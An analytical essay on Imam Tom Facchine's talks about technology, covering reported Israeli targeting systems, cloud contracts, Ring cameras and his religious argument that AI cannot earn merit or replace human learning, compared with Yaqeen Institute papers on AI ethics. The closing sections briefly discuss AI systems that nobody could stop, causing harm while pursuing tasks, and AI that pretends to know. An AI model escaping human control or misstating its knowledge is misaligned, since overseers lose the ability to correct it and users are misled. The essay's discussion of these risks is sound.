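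The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Elliott tries to reconcile the two sides and treats the press reports as allegations. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also suggests that Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) may be less sophisticated and autonomous than reports claimed. But David Kovar, a specialist with US Defence Department contracts, told The National for *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check whether targets were legitimate.

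A crude system is still dangerous if officers act on its output. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly argues in remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that using models known to be inaccurate will make mass civilian casualties normal. Several sources have reported in detail that these systems produced target lists. The main dispute is over how thoroughly people checked the lists before bombing.

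Facchine is less careful about where the systems ran. He says that the lists "were processed through the Nimbus servers", and that all the data the military required was on Google's and especially Amazon's cloud. He gives no source for either claim. The contract shows that the companies sold cloud services to Israel, but not which programs the army ran on them. Google has said that Nimbus is not meant for sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. +972 reported in August 2024 that Israeli military intelligence stored surveillance data about Gaza on Amazon's servers, which supports part of what Facchine says. But in the same report, an Israeli commander described software for marking targets as part of the army's own internal cloud. Facchine's link between Nimbus and Lavender or Gospel is therefore unproven, and "all of the data" is an exaggeration.

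His claim about Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbell cameras, has the least evidence behind it. He first says that Ring comes from "the same technology that was tested out on Palestinians", then that it draws on the Israeli government's experience in Palestine, and finally that it shares technologies that human rights groups say are used to monitor Palestinians. The last version is so broad that it might apply to almost any camera connected to a cloud. The stronger versions need evidence, but he names no component, supplier or human rights group. Ring's technology cannot have begun with the Nimbus contract, because Ring was selling doorbells years earlier and Amazon bought the company in 2018. It could have some other Israeli source, but he doesn't identify one.

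He advises listeners who own a Ring camera to get rid of it. A better argument for doing so is that in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The accusation clearly illustrates his warning in February that every window out is also a window in.

### Who controls the window

Later in the same episode, Facchine says that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had "effectively purchased" TikTok. He adds that there were other investors, and that officially the deal covered TikTok's US operations and a role in auditing its algorithm. He thinks the American government's worry about Chinese propaganda was a pretext, and that the real aim was to stop people seeing what was happening in Gaza. Some members of Congress may well have voted for the 2024 law that forced the sale because of the war. But the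 war can't explain the whole campaign, because the first Trump administration had already tried to force a sale in 2020.

Facchine now describes the old TikTok as a place where news from Gaza escaped the usual filters. In February he had opened with a TikTok dance and warned that "the algorithm" would try to take you down. Both can be true of the same app, but an algorithm always filters the feed it assembles. By November, however, he knew, or thought he knew, who would be adjusting the filter.

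Facchine's talks share a concern with who has power over the person using a device or the person it records, and whether that power serves them. He doesn't oppose all monitoring, and he wants parents to see what their children do online because parents are answerable for their children and want them to be good. Amazon and the Israeli army have no such relationship with the people whose data they hold. He makes a similar argument when he traces opinions back to hidden worldviews. In both cases, he thinks people mistake what others have arranged for their own choice.

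Facchine has not put it in quite those terms himself. His first known talk wholly about AI, *The Truth About AI's Intelligence* (Facchine, 2025), appeared on 3 December 2025, a week after the Amazon episode. The reason he gives for the talk is that people are worried about being replaced, and he doesn't mention Lavender, Amazon or the war, so the dates alone don't show that Gaza led him to the subject. He also says that he has begun to experiment with AI in his own research.

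He does not seem to have made technology a regular subject since. No other episode of *Snapshots with Imam Tom Facchine*, the series that includes the AI talk, has a title about technology up to 10 June 2026. The closest is *Does Islam Actually Oppose Science?* (Facchine, 2026), a talk of 4 February in which he defends Islam against the charge that it is hostile to rational inquiry. An undated talk called *Intelligence vs. Wisdom in Islam*, which the institute promotes alongside *How Islam Completed what Christianity Began*, is probably later than June. It is about Iblis, the devil of the Quran, and may or may not discuss machines. Other remarks on technology may well turn up, since Muslim Central, a site that collects Muslim lectures, had 1,798 recordings in its Facchine feed by November 2026.

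## His argument about artificial intelligence and human knowledge

*The Truth About AI's Intelligence* lasts under eight minutes. Facchine opens with a joke that an AI robot will replace him at the Yaqeen Institute in 2026. He rejects the worry behind the joke, that AI will become so good at learning and fetching information that people will have nothing left to do but sit on the beach, because AI lacks human creativity and because learning has a religious worth that no machine can earn. He doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but they need separating because better technology could refute only the first.

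### The carpenter and the librarian

Facchine's argument about creativity is that God creates from nothing, as with iron, magnesium and water, while people can only rearrange what God has already made. A carpenter, for example, fells a tree, mills it into boards and builds a house. Facchine still finds human work remarkable, because someone had to look at wood, stone or water and think what it might be for. He says AI is "a further degree removed", since it retrieves what people already know and sometimes combines it in interesting ways, especially in pictures and sound. He calls it "a very efficient librarian" and concludes that it doesn't seem to have the creative capacity of human beings, "at least not yet".

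But if people also only rearrange, rearranging can't by itself rule out creativity. The difference would have to be that AI rearranges knowledge instead of timber, but people rearrange knowledge too. A jurist who derives a ruling on a new kind of contract from old texts works entirely with what others have written, and Facchine, who trained in Islamic law, would hardly call him less creative than a carpenter. Facchine's own paper on perennialism takes most of its history from Mark Sedgwick's books and puts it to a new use.

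Facchine's theology of creation doesn't show that people are more creative than AI. God making iron from nothing differs in kind from a smith making a gate out of iron, however skilled the smith is. Nothing in the doctrine implies a similar difference between the smith and a machine. A Muslim could accept everything Facchine says about creation and still think AI is as creative as people are, since both would be working with materials that God supplied.

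His remark about uses is more promising. A person has to want a chair before seeing a tree as material for one. Facchine could argue that AI wants nothing, so it never recognizes what a thing is for unless a person tells it. But a machine without purposes might still find a way to serve human ones that nobody had thought of.

Facchine says it is "well known" that what AI generates is still quite limited compared with what people come up with. He cites no source, and though plenty of people would have agreed in December 2025, there was already evidence against the claim. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method that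 the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and Google DeepMind says this was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

A system that could only retrieve existing knowledge, as a librarian fetches books, could not improve on what people had already found. AlphaEvolve no doubt built on mathematics people had already worked out, as Facchine could reply, but human mathematicians work that way too. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and reported that it improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of them and only matched it in most of the others.

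The words "not yet" allow for change, but in mathematics that change had begun before Facchine spoke. He could still point out that people chose these problems, and choosing a question worth asking is a large part of creative work. A proof is also easier to check than a poem, so success in mathematics doesn't show what AI can do in the arts.

### Chance finds and false confidence

In his own research, Facchine expects AI to save time in collecting existing material. But he says AI only returns what the prompt asks for, so he thinks it will "rob us" of the moment when a reader looking for one thing in an old book finds an excellent quotation.

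People who have worked in a library will recognise this loss of chance finds, but it began before AI, with the index and the search box. A reader can also ask an AI system to suggest things he wasn't looking for. Whether he notices a useful passage depends partly on the questions he already has. Facchine kept a notebook of unanswered questions in Madinah, and a stray line about slavery would have meant more to him than to a student who had never worried about the subject. If AI saves a reader an afternoon of collecting material, he can use that time to browse the shelves.

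He also warns that when there is little information on a subject, AI "will pretend like it knows". *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from his own institute, cites early 2024 evaluations of legal research tools that found hallucination rates (how often a system makes things up) of between 17 and 34 per cent. According to the paper, newer models rarely invent a citation but still misread the context of a case or apply a precedent that doesn't fit. These mistakes are harder for a reader to catch, and they can occur on subjects with plenty of information, so Facchine's warning was too narrow.

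### The prayer for beneficial knowledge

Facchine calls his argument about worth "the heart of the conversation". He begins it with a prayer of the Prophet in which believers ask God to teach them what benefits them, to benefit them by what He has taught them, and to increase their knowledge.

The request to learn what is beneficial implies that some information isn't. Facchine's examples are celebrity gossip, eavesdropping and backbiting. He counts benefit in the afterlife as well as in this life, so a fact can be useful and still harm the person who learns it. Believers then ask to benefit from what they have learned, because they can misuse even good knowledge, including knowledge of the Quran and Sharia, and will suffer for it in the afterlife if they do. They ask for more knowledge only at the end. AI most obviously helps with that last request. It can supply more information than anyone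 could read, but the learner still has to decide what is worth knowing and what to do with it.

Facchine then relies on niyyah, the intention that also matters to An-Na'im's case for a secular state, and on three other religious terms. A mukallaf is a person who is morally responsible before God for what he or she does. Hasanat are the credit that God gives for good deeds, and barakah is the blessing that God places in an act or thing. He doesn't set his reasoning out in steps, but it amounts to this:

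1. Learning is a religious duty, and a person who learns with the right intention is worshipping God.
2. Only a mukallaf, who can form an intention and answer for it, earns credit for worship.
3. AI has no intention and is not a mukallaf, so it earns no credit.
4. However well AI performs a task, then, it cannot do the learner's worship.

Facchine goes too far when he adds that AI has no barakah because it has no intention. The Quran calls rain blessed (50:9), yet rain has no intention, and neither does an old book. Perhaps he only means that AI contributes no blessing of its own. A person who used it well could then still receive one, which would fit his remark that people can use AI for positive things.

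The rest of the argument holds if one accepts its religious premises, regardless of what AI can do. Even a model that solved every open problem in mathematics would earn no religious merit. Someone who disputed this would have to think that a machine could become responsible before God, a possibility Facchine doesn't consider.

Other Muslim thinkers had already taken similar positions. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, describes the view of Yusuf Çelik, who locates human distinctiveness in the capacity to respond to God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle, rather than in intelligence or power, where AI will probably surpass us. Çelik's position would hold even if AI could be creative. So would Facchine's, although he spends about half the talk on creativity.

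Facchine thinks that people, as well as machines, can have knowledge and lack something more important. According to the programme note for his 22 July talk, *Intelligence vs. Wisdom in Islam (And What Iblis Teaches Us)* (Facchine, 2026), some of the most knowledgeable people in Islamic studies are not practising Muslims. In Facchine's terms, those scholars, unlike a machine, would still be answerable for what they did with their learning.

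### A duty and a job

The argument doesn't answer the worry that Facchine started with. People who fear that AI will replace them are usually afraid of losing their work. He tells them that they are irreplaceable because each of them is a mukallaf. A translator who loses her job is still a mukallaf, but that didn't protect her job, because her clients were paying for translations and not for her hasanat.

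Two examples come from the Yaqeen Institute itself, which released Facchine's perennialism paper in an AI-generated voice and, according to a notice on his talk about AI, used AI to produce the transcript. AI did work that people could have done, but those people are still responsible before God.

In a few occupations, the duty and the job are the same. Abdelnour argues that AI cannot lead Muslim prayer because the role requires intention, consciousness of God and humility, and he calls the suggestion that it could a category mistake. On that view, a congregation that replaced its imam with a machine would have no one leading its prayers. Facchine's argument defends his former post as an imam in Utica better than his current one as a research director, since research directors spend much of their day finding, summarising and editing texts.

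### A student and a summary

Facchine would presumably allow a student of Islamic law to have an AI system summarise a chapter on sales that she has to read. The system does a librarian's work, and she earns whatever credit her intention deserves. But whether she has learned what she needed to depends on why she was reading.

If she runs a shop and wants to know whether she may sell goods before they reach her, an accurate summary may be enough. Muslim jurists have written abridgements for students for centuries, and reading one isn't cheating. But her sincerity won't make the summary accurate, just as good intentions don't help the allergic spouse in Facchine's flower example. If the summary omits an exception, God may excuse her, but her customer will still have a bad contract. A printed abridgement carried its author's name, and other scholars could correct it. Since nobody has vouched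 for her summary, she has to check it against the chapter or ask someone who knows the subject.

Someone who wants to become a jurist needs practice in working out the rule from the text, which even a perfect summary can't provide. Facchine's old comparison between prayer and the gym fits this case better than anything in the AI talk. A friend can wake you up and drive you to the gym, but you get no exercise if he lifts the weights for you.

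*AI Authority and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, a paper from Singapore's Islamic religious council (MUIS), retells a short story by Hassan Hasaa'Ree Ali. A young man named Lukman visits his parents' graves, where for a small fee a machine dispenses a smart card that recites the prayers on the visitor's behalf. One day the machine is broken, and he finds that he can't pray without it. Facchine's argument explains why the card's recitation was never Lukman's worship, but not how he lost the ability to pray, which is a practical question about habit. Facchine cites no research on whether students who rely on summaries lose the ability to read difficult texts.

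Summaries would also let the student get through five chapters in the time she now spends on one. Facchine ends the AI talk by urging listeners to "focus on values, not just output". This advice is vague, but he makes it more definite in a later talk, *Are You Sincere?* (Facchine, 2026). He notes there that, according to the Quran, God tests people to see who is best in deed, not who does the most. By that standard, the student would do no better by skimming five chapters than by understanding one.

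### The institute's rules

Two days before the talk, the Yaqeen Institute published its policy on AI. In *How Yaqeen Institute Approaches AI*, AbuTaleb, Aboussad and Alkiek (2025) compare AI to a research assistant and say people remain responsible for the truth. Like Facchine, they describe knowledge as a moral and spiritual pursuit. Facchine doesn't mention the policy or appear in it, and they revised it in July 2026, so the resemblance probably reflects a view common at the institute.

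The policy has a better illustration than any in his talk. Two men separately asked Ibn Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, whether God could forgive someone who had killed a believer. Ibn Abbas told one man no because he suspected him of planning a murder, and told the other yes because he had already killed and wanted to repent. AbuTaleb and colleagues think this kind of judgment would be entirely lost with a machine. That may be too confident, since it is another prediction about what AI can do, and AbuTaleb's later paper counts tailoring answers to the questioner among AI's benefits.

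That paper, published on 12 June 2026, looks for rules that developers and users could follow. Its method is fiqh al-muwazanat, the jurisprudence of balancing, which weighs benefits and harms when no clear prohibition settles the matter. The Quranic model is verse 2:219, according to which wine and gambling have some benefit but their sin is greater. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the method to fatwas, weighing AI's potential to bring guidance to Muslims who live far from any scholar against the risk that it could spread plausible errors and weaken the habit of consulting living teachers.

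They conclude that AI may pass on settled rulings, help qualified scholars search texts, and teach the basics with clear warnings. It may not issue fatwas by itself or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. The student may therefore use AI for her chapter on sales, but not to ask whether her own contract is valid.

They may give too little weight to easier access to guidance. They treat it as an improvement, not a necessity, because a delayed fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith. Yet they also say that for many Muslims the alternative to AI is no guidance at all. People without guidance will have to guess, and AI might well be wrong less often than they would be.

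They answer one objection that Facchine's talk invites, that teachers and culture "program" scholars much as data trains a model. They reject the comparison, but argue that even if it were true of training, a scholar would still form an intention, give reasons for his ruling and answer for it before God and the community. This argument is firmer than the image of the librarian because it doesn't depend on AI being uncreative.

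Facchine, like AbuTaleb and colleagues, holds that only human beings are mukallaf. He uses this to reassure the learner, while they use it to stop companies from blaming their machines. Under Islamic law, a person who directly causes harm is liable even if the act was permitted, while one who contributes indirectly is liable if he did something impermissible and the link to the harm is firm. If the student sold goods relying on a bad summary, she would probably have to compensate her customer for the loss. The company might also be liable if it had knowingly sold an unreliable tool for that purpose.

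### Control and regulation

In his talk, Facchine does not discuss liability, who should regulate AI companies, what to do for people who lose their incomes, or whether people could become unable to stop or correct AI. He mentions the idea of AI running everything only to dismiss it.

Facchine took a darker tone two months later in his talk on science, where he named AI alongside nuclear weapons and surveillance as examples of the havoc caused by "atheistic science" without moral limits. He also mentioned fears of "techno-feudalism" and said that the world needs Islam's balance between advancement and ethics more than ever. He proposed no rules, and he didn't explain why AI belonged with nuclear weapons and surveillance, which doesn't fit the comparison of AI to a librarian. Pakistan has nuclear weapons too, so being a Muslim state does not ensure the restraint he wants.

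He has since returned to surveillance in *Why Flock Cameras Aren't Making Us Safer*, but AI does not appear in any later title in the Snapshots series up to November 2026. He may have discussed regulation or loss of control, but neither has been the announced subject of a talk in the series.

Facchine's argument about intention doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI. A flood can drown people without niyyah, or intention in the religious sense, and an AI system could likewise do great harm while pursuing a task.

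AbuTaleb and colleagues come closer to the problem when they call for guardrails and human approval of AI systems' actions. But they assume that designers can constrain these systems, and they blame harm mainly on companies that release them too early. They also say a model's creators cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer, which makes it harder to be sure the constraints will hold. Liability determines who pays after harm has occurred, which would be little use against a system nobody could stop. Islamic law also has a principle of blocking the means to harm before it occurs. They use this principle to argue against AI fatwas, but it could equally support a ban on releasing systems their makers can't reliably control.
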